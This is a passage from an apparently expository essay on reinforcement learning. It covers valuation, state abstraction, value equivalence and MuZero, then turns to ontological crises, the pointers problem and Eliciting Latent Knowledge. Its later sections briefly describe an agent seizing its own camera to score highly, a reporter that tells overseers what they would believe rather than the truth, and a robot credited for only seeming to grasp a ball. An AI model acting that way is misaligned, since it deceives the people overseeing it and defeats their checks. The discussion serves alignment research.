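Other goals violate continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. No single number can represent this preference. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that, without continuity, utilities become lists of numbers that the agent compares in dictionary order, so the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal. Shakerinava and colleagues extend his theorem to sequential decisions. In their safety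 example, an agent first compares the probabilities of staying safe and uses expected reward only to break ties.

An agent at the two doors with such preferences would never open either door, because no number of growls reduces the probability of meeting the tiger to zero. People evidently do not treat their own death this way, since they cross roads to buy coffee. The approach is more plausible when some options are equally safe, or when the agent must reach a goal as reliably as possible and speed is a secondary aim.

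Several rewards together can also define a task without ranking everything. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional reward characterises that set. In the XOR task, one reward could count uses of action 1 and another uses of action 2, and a policy would be acceptable if it earned enough of both. Bowling and colleagues point out that this greater expressive power requires violating at least one axiom.

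Preferences can also violate completeness. Someone who cannot say whether justice matters more than mercy may have no preference relation between them, not even indifference. One test is to improve one option slightly. Someone who was indifferent should now prefer the improved option, but someone who found the options incomparable may still be unable to rank them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can express only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences if one option ranks above another only when all the functions agree, but this ranking may not determine which action to choose.

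### Valuing goals in isolation

Classical planning avoids all these numbers by specifying a goal, such as being outside with the key. The philosopher Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, objects that the value of a goal depends on the plan that achieves it. In his example, someone wants vanilla ice cream, and a friend offers to provide it if they eat a dill pickle first. This plan achieves the goal, but the pickle makes the ice cream much less enjoyable.

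Pollock defines the value of P in a context C as what P adds to it:

V(P in C) = V(P and C) − V(C)

Suppose the ice cream alone is worth 5, the pickle alone −1 and the two together −2. After the pickle, the ice cream adds −2 − (−1) = −1, so its value has become negative. Plans affect one another in the same way. An errand may leave enough time to visit a friend but make the visit too rushed to enjoy, so an agent should evaluate its plans together.

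A Markov decision process handles the pickle correctly as long as the state records it. Pollock objects that this approach values only total states of the world, and there are too many of them. Even 300 two-valued variables give 2^300 (about 10^90) states, more than his estimate of the number of elementary particles in the universe. He concludes that a real agent needs goals to direct its search for plans, but must then judge each plan by all its effects.

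Pollock applies the same reasoning to preferences. If an agent cares about 150 features of a situation, each either present or absent, there are about 10^45 combinations, and no agent could store a ranking of them all. It could instead store a number for each feature and add the numbers up, with a separate entry for each exception, such as ice cream after a pickle. This requires numbers that the agent can meaningfully add, which a ranking doesn't provide. Exceptions must also be uncommon. Pollock defends that assumption by analogy with causal reasoning, where we assume that a process will continue to work in a new setting unless we have a reason to think otherwise.

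His objection applies to listing states, not to the definition of a value function. An agent that estimates values from a few features can have a value function over 2^300 states without storing a number for each. But its estimates will be wrong for any exception it has not learned.

### Inside the world model or beside it

Researchers disagree about whether the valuation is part of the world model. *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality* (2026) defines each outcome as an observation paired with a reward, so a model that predicts outcomes must also predict rewards. AIXI and the usual definition in reinforcement learning do the same. This makes sense if the 1 that the machine earns is a customer's payment, because the size of the payment is a fact about the world and a model that predicts 2 is wrong.

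Bowling and colleagues instead define goals as preferences between histories. Their definition does not mention the environment, which only limits the histories that can occur. Shakerinava and colleagues consider this separation an advantage when the environment is complex or unknown. On this view, the payment is part of the history, and the utility function specifies how much the payment matters. No observation can show that a utility function is false, though people can still criticise it.

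Much of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish the signal an agent receives from the standard by which the agent or its designer judges what happens. A world model can predict the signal, but the standard is not a prediction. A value function is neither a signal nor a standard, because it combines a standard with predictions about the world. Some researchers nevertheless train models only to predict value.

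Keeping the parts separate lets an agent revise its decisions when one part changes. Suppose the price of repairing the machine rises from 2 to 5. An owner who has stored only the values 7.52 and 4.77 cannot tell whether to repair it. One who has stored the transition and reward functions can change one number, solve the Bellman equation again and find that repair is no longer worthwhile. Psychologists use a similar test on animals. Abel and Ho explain that if experimenters move the water in a maze and a rat soon stops going to the old location, psychologists take this as evidence that the rat was pursuing a goal and not following a habit.

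This separation has limits. Abel and colleagues show that even when Alice can express a task in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them. She may therefore be unable to give Bob the right rewards if she does not know which environment he will be in.

A valuation also takes its inputs from the world model. According to *Values*, an agent's values must ultimately refer to the states of its own model, so if learning changes those states, the valuation may become meaningless. Pollock gives the example of an agent that is supposed to value democracy. It would need the concept of democracy, which it could hardly have without knowing a great deal about the world. A designer could build in that knowledge, but the agent would then fail in any world that differed from its built-in model. Pollock therefore thinks that sophisticated agents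 have to acquire most of their values as they learn.

Aronowitz goes further and argues that, in people, dividing the world into states is part of valuing. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer cares about keeping meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", which can lead to a different meal than "spicy or not?" would. For Aronowitz, Masha is ambivalent and could resolve the conflict by changing either her explicit values or the way she divides up her options, whereas on the usual view only the division is out of date.

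Aronowitz accepts that the usual view fits some artificial agents. The designer of a robot that walks through hedge mazes can fix the rewards and then choose the set of states that best balances the quality of the plans against the computation required. The states then contain no information about values beyond what the rewards contain. The ways people divide the world into states have other sources. In one experiment she cites, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion.

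This evidence shows that people's states do not come entirely from their current goals, but not that the states are values. A grammatical habit can affect where someone divides a film without expressing anything that person cares about. Aronowitz acknowledges that she knows of no study that has looked for past values in people's present divisions. Her argument is stronger as a claim about how to explain behaviour. Two people with the same beliefs and explicit preferences may choose differently because one compares windows by the number of panes and the other by whether birds can see the coating.

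## When two models are equivalent, and what a model may leave out

Two models can divide the world into different states and still make the same predictions. In the two-door problem, one model might record the colour of the doors and another might ignore it. Which differences matter depends on what the model is for. A designer building a virtual environment to test AI agents needs every prediction to be right, because she doesn't know what the agents will do. A model that an agent uses only to choose well can leave out much more.

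### Merging states

Rosas and colleagues count two models as equivalent if they generate the same interface, meaning that they give every sequence of observations the same probability for every sequence of actions. The usual way to shrink a model without changing its interface is bisimulation. It sorts the states into classes so that any two states s and s′ in the same class satisfy

P(o, next state in C | s, a) = P(o, next state in C | s′, a)

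for every action a, observation o and class C. The model then needs only one state per class. Two states in a class give each observation the same probability and lead to the same classes afterwards, so the same argument applies at the next step, and no sequence of actions can tell them apart. The definition that Rosas and colleagues print compares the observations and the next classes separately. That is too weak when an observation carries information about the next state, but their proofs use the joint condition.

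A card game adapted from Rosas and colleagues shows how much a model can leave out. A robot turns over the top card of a shuffled deck, sees only whether it is red or black, and sets it aside. It can also put all the cards back and shuffle. A full deck has 52! (about 8 × 10⁶⁷) orderings. Bisimulation merges the orderings that have the same pattern of colours, since the robot would never notice if the two of hearts and the nine of diamonds changed places. This leaves about 5 × 10¹⁴ patterns, which can't be merged further because the robot could tell any two of them apart by turning over the cards.

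The robot itself needs far fewer states. If it has seen r red and b black cards since the last shuffle, the next card is red with probability (26 − r)/(52 − r − b), whatever order the cards came in. Each count runs from 0 to 26, so 27² = 729 pairs of counts replace the 52! orderings until the next shuffle, when both counts return to zero. None of the 729 pairs is redundant, even though some give the same probability for the next card. For example, the chance of a red card is one half both at the start and when one card of each colour remains, but in the second case a black card is certain to follow a red one.

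In the published version, the robot puts each card at the back of the deck, and Rosas and colleagues still treat the two counts as all it needs to remember. The counts are enough to predict the next card until the robot has gone through the whole deck. After that, because there is no shuffle, the colours repeat in the same order, and a robot that remembers the order can predict every card. The counts don't record that order. After two cards, red then black gives the same counts as black then red, but the 53rd card will be red in the first case and black in the second. The robot therefore has to remember the whole sequence of colours, which takes at least one state for each possible sequence.

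### States made of predictions

The counts summarise what the robot has seen. Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed in 2001 that a state could instead list predictions of what the agent would see next. In their predictive state representations, each entry is the probability of certain observations if the agent took certain actions. The list must have enough entries to determine the probabilities of all other sequences of actions and observations.

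In the two-door problem, a single prediction is enough. Let q be the probability that the next growl will seem to come from the left if the agent listens. Wherever the tiger is, the probability of hearing one growl from the left and then one from the right is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, and the same is true of right and then left. The agent can therefore update q without a belief about the tiger:

after a growl from the left, q′ = (q − 0.1275)/q

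after a growl from the right, q′ = 0.1275/(1 − q)

The prediction q starts at 0.5, then rises to 0.745 after one growl from the left and to 0.83 after a second. After the agent opens a door, q returns to 0.5. The prediction carries the same information as the belief, since q = 0.15 + 0.7 × b(left), but it refers only to things the agent can observe. The agent can compare its predictions with the growls it hears, but it never sees the tiger's position while it listens.

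### Why merging can stop too early

Bisimulation reduced the orderings of the deck to 5 × 10¹⁴ patterns, but a model with 729 states generates the same interface. The larger model fixes the colour of every card when the robot shuffles, while the smaller one draws each colour at random when the robot turns the card over. Merging patterns cannot turn the larger model into the smaller one, because no two patterns lead to the same predictions. The result of merging therefore depends on the model one starts with.

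Rosas and colleagues identify a further obstacle: bisimulation merges only states with identical predictions, so it can keep a state whose predictions are just an average of those of other states. Suppose a designer adds a third state, "undecided", to the two-door problem for the time just after a door has opened. If the agent listens in this state, it hears a growl from either side with probability 0.5, and the tiger then takes up a position behind the door the growl came from with probability 0.85. The chance of a growl from the left is 0.85 in the state "left", 0.15 in "right" and 0.5 in "undecided", so bisimulation can't merge any of them. But for every sequence of actions, the predictions of "undecided" are the average of those of "left" and "right". The designer can therefore delete "undecided" and have the model move to "left" or "right" with equal probability instead.

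Sometimes one state's predictions are a combination, but not an average, of the other states' predictions. Suppose a box has two hidden switches. A robot can set both as it likes and then test one, but testing either switch resets both at random.

| Setting | Probability that the first switch tests "on" | Probability that the second switch tests "on" |
|---|---|---|
| Off, off | 0 | 0 |
| On, off | 1 | 0 |
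| Off, on | 0 | 1 |
| On, on | 1 | 1 |

The last row equals the second plus the third minus the first, so a model can drop "on, on" and represent it by giving the other three settings the "probabilities" −1, 1 and 1. These add up to 1 and give the right answer for either test. An ordinary model needs four states, because a state that guarantees "on" in both tests cannot also represent a setting that guarantees "off" in one of them.

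Rosas and colleagues describe an algorithm that removes all redundancies of this kind from a finite model, if negative numbers are allowed. The smaller model still gives correct probabilities for observations, but nobody can run it as a simulation, because a simulation can't draw a state with probability −1. Its states also no longer describe ways the world could be. Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for finding the smallest model that uses only ordinary probabilities.

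### The smallest model an agent can track

These difficulties disappear for models whose states an agent could work out from its own history. Rosas and colleagues define a slightly wider group, the predictive models, in which the state adds no information about future observations once the history is known. The card counts meet this condition, but the order of the deck doesn't, since someone who knew it could predict colours that the robot can't. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging reduces every predictive model of an interface to the same smallest form, called the ε-transducer.

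1. Suppose a history h can leave the model in state s. Since s adds nothing to h, the two give the same predictions.
2. If another history h′ can also lead to s, then h′ gives the same predictions as s, and therefore the same as h.
3. Each state thus belongs to exactly one class of histories that agree about the future. The present class, the next action and the next observation determine the next class, so bisimulation can merge all the states that belong to one class.
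4. The classes depend only on the interface, so every predictive model ends up with the same ones.

Step 1 fails for the hidden states of the two-door problem. After one growl from the left, the agent should expect another with probability 0.745. The probability is 0.85 in the state "left" and 0.15 in the state "right", and only their weighted average equals 0.745.

The ε-transducer is the smallest predictive model, but it can be much larger than a model with hidden states. In the card game, its states are the 729 pairs of counts. In the two-door problem, it has infinitely many states, one for each possible difference between the numbers of left and right growls, although the tiger has only two positions. A designer running a simulation would choose the two-state model. The ε-transducer is more useful for working out what an agent could learn through its interface, because finer distinctions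 don't change what the agent should expect.

### Keeping only what decisions require

An agent with a fixed valuation function can merge states that lead to different predictions, as long as the differences don't affect its choices. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) arranges the existing rules for merging states in a hierarchy, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five of them. The examples below illustrate these five rules with machines that can each do one last job or be scrapped. The discount factor is 0.9, so a payment of 1.11 at the next step is worth about 1 now.

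| Machine | If the owner runs it | If the owner sells it | It can merge with machine A if merged states need only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Earns 1 | Earns 0.5 | – |
| B, in another colour | Earns 1 | Earns 0.5 | Rewards and transitions |
| C | Earns 1.11 at the next step | Earns 0.5 | The value of each action under every policy |
| D | Earns 1.11 at the next step if the owner then sends an invoice | Earns 0.5 | The value of each action if the owner acts optimally afterwards |
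| E | Earns 1 | Earns 0.2 | The best action and its value |
| F | Earns 3 | Earns 0.5 | The best action |

The first rule is bisimulation, with rewards among the things to predict. Each rule allows every merger that the rules above it allow, and more. For example, the third rule merges machines A and D because D is as good as A for an owner who acts optimally. The second rule keeps them separate because a forgetful owner would earn nothing by running D.

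Coarser rules for merging states keep less of the information needed for planning. An owner who merges A and F will correctly run whichever machine he has, but he can't tell from the merged state that F is the better one to buy. If he merges A and E, he can value both, but only while running them is the best option. If the last job is cancelled, he won't know what scrap price to expect.

All five rules require exact equality. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that such rules merge nothing in an environment where no two situations are exactly alike. They study rules that merge states that are only similar, such as a machine that earns 1 and another that earns 1.001. The owner may accept a small loss of value, but Rosas and colleagues reject approximate merging in a virtual environment for testing unknown agents because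 it distorts the interface.

### Value equivalence

A model can also keep all its states and get the transitions wrong where this does no harm. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when this is possible. For a policy π and a function v that scores states, let

T_π v(s) = the expected value of R(s, a) + γv(s′)

where the policy selects a and the model determines the reward and the next state s′. This is one step of the Bellman equation with π in place of the best action. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same T_π v for every policy and function in those sets.

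Suppose that after a day's work a machine is in good condition with probability 0.5, worn with probability 0.1 and broken with probability 0.4. Its owner values the three conditions at 9, 5 and 0. A repair shop earns 10 from a broken machine and nothing from the others.

| Model | Good | Worn | Broken | Expected value to the owner | Expected value to the repair shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5 | 4 |
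| "Always worn" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The second model is simpler but wrong nine times out of ten. The owner still loses nothing by using it to plan one step ahead, though it is useless to the repair shop.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can shrink the set of value-equivalent models but never enlarge it. In the example, the owner's and the repair shop's valuations together rule out every set of probabilities except the true one. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so only two are free, and each valuation fixes one relation between them. In general, a model that is value equivalent for all policies and all functions must describe the environment perfectly.

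Grimm and colleagues also show that fitting a model to the observed transitions can be the wrong method when the model is too simple to get everything right. If a model of the machine can predict only one next state, "good" is the prediction that is right most often, but it would lead the owner to expect 9 instead of 5. Predicting "worn" would be right less often but would give him the correct value of 5, which is all he needs from the model. Their theorem shows that maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting probabilities to data, can fail in the same way.

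Their definition covers single steps and arbitrary functions. A later version, in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), requires only that the model assign the correct value function to each policy in the set. A model that does this for all deterministic policies is sufficient for optimal planning. With this requirement, value equivalence is close to the second rule in the hierarchy above, which merges states whose actions have the same value under every policy.

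### MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero (2020) is the best-known program that learns a model of this kind. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched for good moves using a perfect model of the rules. MuZero learned its own model, matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, and achieved the best results of its time on Atari video games.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes the three parts of MuZero. A representation function turns the current state of the game into a latent state, which is a list of numbers. A dynamics function takes a latent state and an action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. A prediction function estimates the value of a latent state and the probabilities of good actions there, which the paper calls the policy prior. MuZero uses all three to search a tree of possible action sequences, and the policy prior directs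 the search towards promising branches.

During training, MuZero takes a segment of real play and runs its model through the same actions. It then adjusts all three parts so that the model's rewards match the real rewards, its action probabilities match the choices favoured by the search, and its values match an estimate built from later rewards and further search. Training doesn't penalise the model for failing to reproduce the screen or the board, so a latent state can omit anything that doesn't help to predict rewards, values and choices. According to He and colleagues, *Proper Value Equivalence* shows that reducing a simplified version of MuZero's training error also limits the model's error in value.

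He et al. tested whether the resulting models are value equivalent. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout, then compared each agent's model with the true one.

- When the models evaluated the policy that had produced their training data, errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew as the horizon lengthened.
- The less likely an agent was to take a sequence of actions, the larger the model's error for that sequence.
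- In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later.

The third result matters most for planning, since planning is meant to improve on the current policy. He and his colleagues therefore removed the policy prior, so that the search treated all actions alike, and replaced the learned values at the ends of branches with random play inside the model. Search with the learned model then failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. It worked somewhat in the pole task, but much less well than search with the true model. With the policy prior restored, planning did modestly better than the prior alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks.

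The policy prior thus also keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. He and colleagues suspect that the model helps mainly by giving MuZero a richer way to represent values and policies, and less by letting it discover new plans. They studied only one algorithm in three deterministic environments, and note that programs with additional training objectives may behave differently. Their findings are consistent with the theory of value equivalence. The theory specifies what a value-equivalent model can do, but training on an agent's own experience may not produce a model that is value-equivalent for policies the agent has never tried.

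### What a latent state must preserve

Recent work treats the choice of what to preserve as the central question in designing a world model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a value-aware model as correct about value but deliberately wrong about the full range of observations. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) compares models by what their latent states are sufficient for. If the model is correct, an exact belief state is sufficient for both prediction and control, whatever the rewards for the hidden states. Other states may be sufficient for prediction but not for control, as in the medicine example. A model that predicts well from passive records may also be wrong about untried actions, as in the skipper's log example.

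Kim concludes that preserving more information does not by itself make a latent state better, and that researchers should test prediction and planning separately. A convincing video of a robot's next few seconds is poor evidence that the robot could plan with the model that generated it. Researchers have to test planning by using the model to control something, and test predictions about untried actions by substituting actions the model was not trained on in that situation.

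Kim also ranks models from least to most selective: those that reconstruct every pixel, those like MuZero, and causal models. The placement of causal models is doubtful, because a model that can predict the effects of many different interventions has to preserve more information than one that supports only a single valuation, even if both ignore the pixels.

The trade-off is easiest to see when the task changes. The zookeeper looking for a lost tiger could keep the two-door model and change only its rewards, but the repair shop can't use the "always worn" model, because it no longer contains the probability of a breakdown. Someone who builds a model before knowing what it is for would do better to preserve the full interface or an exact belief state, though either takes much more memory and computation. Even an exact belief state covers only valuations of the states in the model, so a belief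 about which door the tiger is behind will not help a zookeeper who starts to care about the tiger's health.

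## When the variables a valuation refers to change

If the zookeeper starts to care about the tiger's health, someone can add a variable for it to the model. It is harder when the valuation stays the same but the agent adopts a better model that lacks the variables the valuation takes as input, because the valuation is then undefined. Writers on AI call this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. *Ontological crisis* compares the problem to a believer's loss of faith in God, after which many of the believer's goals stop making sense.

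### Diamonds without atoms

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. One can measure diamond by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four others, so the goal looks easy to define, but *ontology identification* describes how this definition could fail. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the model they give the agent, each atom is a basic object with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bound to it. The valuation function counts the type-6 objects bound to exactly four others.

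The agent then finds evidence that atoms have parts. A model whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons contains no type-6 objects, so the count is zero whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent gives this model a probability of 99.9% and gives the other 0.1% to the strange hypothesis that the world consists of indivisible atoms and that a giant computer made of them simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent's actions can change the count only under the strange hypothesis, so that hypothesis determines all its decisions. If the programmers allow only models made of atoms, the agent will believe the strange hypothesis outright and act in the same way.

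A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and keep making diamonds. According to *ontology identification*, nobody has a formula that produces this behaviour. An agent would also face the problem long before it made discoveries in physics, because switching to a more efficient representation of diamonds would also cause it.

AIXI avoids the difficulty because its rewards are part of its input, and the possible inputs stay the same whichever model it uses. But an agent that values certain inputs, such as pictures of diamonds, can score highly by taking control of its own camera.

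### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a way to carry a utility function over from an old model to a new one. Both models have finitely many hidden states, and they share the same actions and observations. A map φ translates each new state s into a probability distribution over old states t. The utility of the new state is the average

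U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

The difficult part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the models, not the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, it should nearly be one. He therefore introduces a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and chooses the pair that lets each model simulate the other as well as possible. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one can translate the state into the old model, take the action there and translate the result back. De Blanc compares this prediction with the new model's own, does the same in the opposite direction, and compares the observations that the two models predict.

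He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. If an outcome is certain in the model and has probability q in the simulation, the divergence is −log q, which is zero when q is 1. The best maps minimise the sum of the divergences over all actions and states.

De Blanc's example is an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor and can see when it is at either end. It believes the corridor has four locations, then learns that there are five. A computer search found several local optima. The best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divided the centre of the new corridor about equally between the two middle locations of the old one. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, which preserves the agent's original goal.

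### From two locations to three

In a smaller corridor, the answer can depend on an arbitrary choice. Suppose the agent believed there were only two locations, left and right, and gave them utilities of 0 and 1. It now learns there is a third location in the middle. The corridor is dark, so every location looks the same. The agent has one button for moving left and one for moving right.

In the old model, pressing "right" at the left end takes the agent to the right end. In the new model it takes the agent only to the middle, so the models agree better if the middle counts as the right end. The left button gives an equally strong reason to count the middle as the left end. De Blanc's sum is smallest when the middle counts as half left and half right, which gives the middle a utility of 0.5.

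If the agent has a second left button that does exactly what the first does, De Blanc's sum double-counts errors about moving left, because it has a term for every action.

| Buttons | Best translation of "middle" | Utility of the middle |
|---|---|---|
| One left, one right | Half left, half right | 0.5 |
| Two left, one right | Left | 0 |
| One left, two right | Right | 1 |

The corridor and the agent's original goal are the same in every row. But suppose the agent must choose between the middle for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of the right end and a 70% chance of the left end. It should take the gamble only in the second row. A designer could also ignore duplicate buttons or weight each button by how often the agent uses it. De Blanc's requirements don't determine which of these methods to use.

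A symmetrical model causes a worse failure. Suppose an agent has one button, which moves it between two identical rooms, and it values being in one of them. Even if the model does not change, mapping each room to the other is as good an isomorphism as mapping each to itself, and it reverses the agent's goal. The agent may remember which room it is in, but de Blanc's criterion depends only on the models. He calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models, and he published it to draw attention to the problem rather than to settle it.

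### Reverse Bayesianism

Decision theorists have studied a related problem, in which a person discovers a possibility she had never considered. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot handle this because it only removes possibilities and rescales the rest. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, start from Karni's definition of a state as a function from actions to consequences. Two actions and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, including the original four. Discovering a third action instead raises it to eight by splitting each original state in two. Karni calls the first change a genuine expansion and the second a refinement.

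Their rule is that the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. For any two old states s and s′ that the person thought possible,

P_new(s) / P_new(s′) = P_old(s) / P_old(s′)

Suppose a cook thinks that an egg is good with probability 0.9 and rotten with probability 0.1, and then discovers that eggs can have two yolks. If he gives double yolks a probability of 0.02, the probabilities of good and rotten fall to 0.882 and 0.098, so their ratio is still nine to one. When a new action splits the old states, the rule applies the same way to the sets of new states that replace them.

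The rule also covers events that a person had considered impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but it had not occurred to them that the bowls could contribute to the fever. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, whereas Karni and Vierø's rule gives probability to the newly possible states and reduces the probabilities of all the others in proportion.

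The rule rests on two main assumptions about preferences. A discovery changes neither how the person ranks lotteries over the old consequences nor how she ranks acts that differ only in the old states. The utility function for the larger set of consequences therefore agrees with the old one on the old consequences, apart from the choice of zero point and unit. But the theory does not determine the probability of a double yolk, or whether the cook should value finding one.

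Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory does not explain where a person's first probabilities come from either. Once the person has made the discovery, an observer can infer her new probabilities from her choices. The same answer works for utilities if the cook already has preferences about double yolks, but it does not help a designer whose agent has no such preferences.

Later work relaxes some of these limits. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some old states as well as add new ones. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine, and assign a utility to those unknown consequences. The diamond maker's problem is different because the new model does not contain the old consequences. An axiom that preserves the ranking of lotteries over arrangements of indivisible atoms is of no use in a model without such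 atoms until someone has translated those arrangements into the new model's terms.

### The pointers problem

According to *Values*, the same difficulty arises between two agents with different models, even if neither changes its model. John Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem* examines the case in which an AI system is supposed to act on the values of a person whose model differs from its own.

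Wentworth treats a person as an ideal agent with a causal model, who chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Most inputs to the utility function are latent variables, which the person infers rather than observes. People care about trees, cars and other people, not the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, and never find out whether they are.

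An AI that learns from people's judgements can easily confuse what people value with what they see of it. In Wentworth's example, the AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but fails to notice a genocide that the pictures do not show. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

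It seems that an AI should pursue what a person values, not the person's estimate of it. But it is unclear what this means when the person values something that an accurate model has no variable for, such as the happiness of ghosts. If the AI uses the person's model, its predictions may be wrong, and if it uses its own, the utility function may lack an input. The pointers problem is to determine which features of the world, or of another agent's model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means.

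Observing people's choices is not enough to solve this problem. A choice reveals only the person's estimates, and nothing about things the person cannot affect, such as the happiness of strangers far away. Wentworth is more hopeful about variables like "tree", because even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree provides information about others.

### Variables that two agents must share

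In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell state conditions that guarantee one agent's latent variable has a translation in another's model. In the simplest exact case, with two sets of observations X and Y, a latent variable N is natural if X and Y are independent given N, and N can be worked out from X alone and from Y alone.

Suppose a second agent assigns the same probabilities to X and Y but explains them with a different latent variable M, so that X and Y are independent given M. It can then compute N from M:

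1. N is a function of X, and it is also a function of Y.
2. X and Y are independent given M, so any function of X is independent of any function of Y given M.
3. N is therefore independent of itself given M. This is possible only if M leaves no uncertainty about N.

In the two-door problem, the growls are independent given the side the tiger is on, but one growl does not determine that side. If the tiger stays where it is, each of two batches of 21 growls nearly determines it, because the majority in each batch is right about 99.99% of the time. Another agent whose model explains both batches must have something in that model that indicates where the tiger is, whatever name the agent gives it.

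The result also applies to an old theory and its successor. If many separate tests can each identify a stone as diamond, a nuclear model that explains how the tests agree must contain enough information to identify diamond. This holds only if the old theory predicts the tests correctly, and the agents must still work out which of their words refer to which natural latents.

The guarantee does not cover everything people value. For example, friends may care about a person's unhappiness even if she hides it well. She may show no sign of it in most conversations, so it does not meet the second condition.

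### Learning a translation from answers

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) approaches the problem through training. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's latent variables may contain the information that the diamond is gone, so the designers train a second system, the reporter, to answer questions from those variables. They can check its answers only in cases that people understand.

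Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. One translates the AI's variables into human terms, and the other predicts what a person watching the cameras would say. They differ when the cameras mislead people, which is when the designers most need the truth. A commenter on *implications of automated ontology identification* warns that a strict requirement that reporters be simple could exclude the translator, because it may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated model. The approach assumes that the AI's model contains the answer and that some training method would select the translator without examples of the hard cases.

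*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead models what the person giving feedback believes. It describes an experiment in which evaluators watched a simulated robot hand on video and sometimes gave it credit for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If the designers know that an evaluator believed the hand was grasping the ball, they can treat the score as a judgement about grasping.

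A human belief model contains a set of features, a function λ that gives the true strength of each feature in a history, and a function ε that gives the strength the evaluator believes it has after an observation. If R lists how much the evaluator likes each feature, then

true value of a history = Σ (true strength of each feature) × R(feature)

score given to an observation = Σ (believed strength of each feature) × R(feature)

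Suppose the features are "grasps the ball" and "scratches the table".

| Video | What happens | What the evaluator believes | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neither | Grasp only | 5 | 0 |
| B | Grasp and scratch | Grasp and scratch | 2 | 2 |

Video A shows that a grasp is worth 5, and video B then shows that a scratch is worth −3. An AI that took the scores at face value would prefer the behaviour in video A, which achieves nothing. With video A alone, the value of a scratch would be unknown. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the value of every possible history if the evaluator's beliefs about the observations linearly cover the combinations of features that can occur.

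Designers who do not know the evaluator's exact features can use a different set, provided that a linear map translates it into the evaluator's features and is consistent with the evaluator's beliefs about the observations. Lang and Forré suggest looking for such a set inside large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and does not test the idea. The method also assumes that values are a weighted sum of features and that each feature has a true strength in every real history. For a feature like "the ghosts are happy", the second assumption presupposes a solution to the pointers problem.

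### Whether there is a right translation

A person's values may leave some questions unanswered until someone revises those values. One example in *ontology identification* is carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. A valuation that counted indivisible carbon atoms does not determine whether a stone made of carbon-14 is diamond. Similarly, someone who used to value whole human minds, and learns that minds have parts, must decide how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of those parts but not others. Any new definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities will imply an answer, so choosing the definition is partly a moral decision.

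This is a problem for methods that use answers to factual questions to learn a translation. If the learned translation also settles what people should value in new cases, the information about their values must have come from somewhere. The commenter on *implications of automated ontology identification* suggests that it came from the assumption that a true boundary exists. Anyone who thinks values are partly indeterminate will reject that assumption for at least some cases.

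Having the AI ask its programmers about unclear cases may not work, because the AI also needs a definition of "programmer". If that definition refers to indivisible carbon atoms, the AI may be unable to find any programmers to ask.

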